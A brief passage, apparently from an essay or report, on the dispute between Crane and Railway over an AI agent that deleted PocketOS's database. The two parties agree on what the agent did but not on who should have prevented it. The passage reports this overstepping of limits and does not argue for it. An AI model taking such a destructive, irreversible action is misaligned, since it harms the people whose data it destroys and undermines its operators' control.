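Crane and Railway largely agreed on what the agent had done in the case of PocketOS's deleted database, but they disagreed about who should have prevented it. Better tracing would therefore have done little to end their argument.
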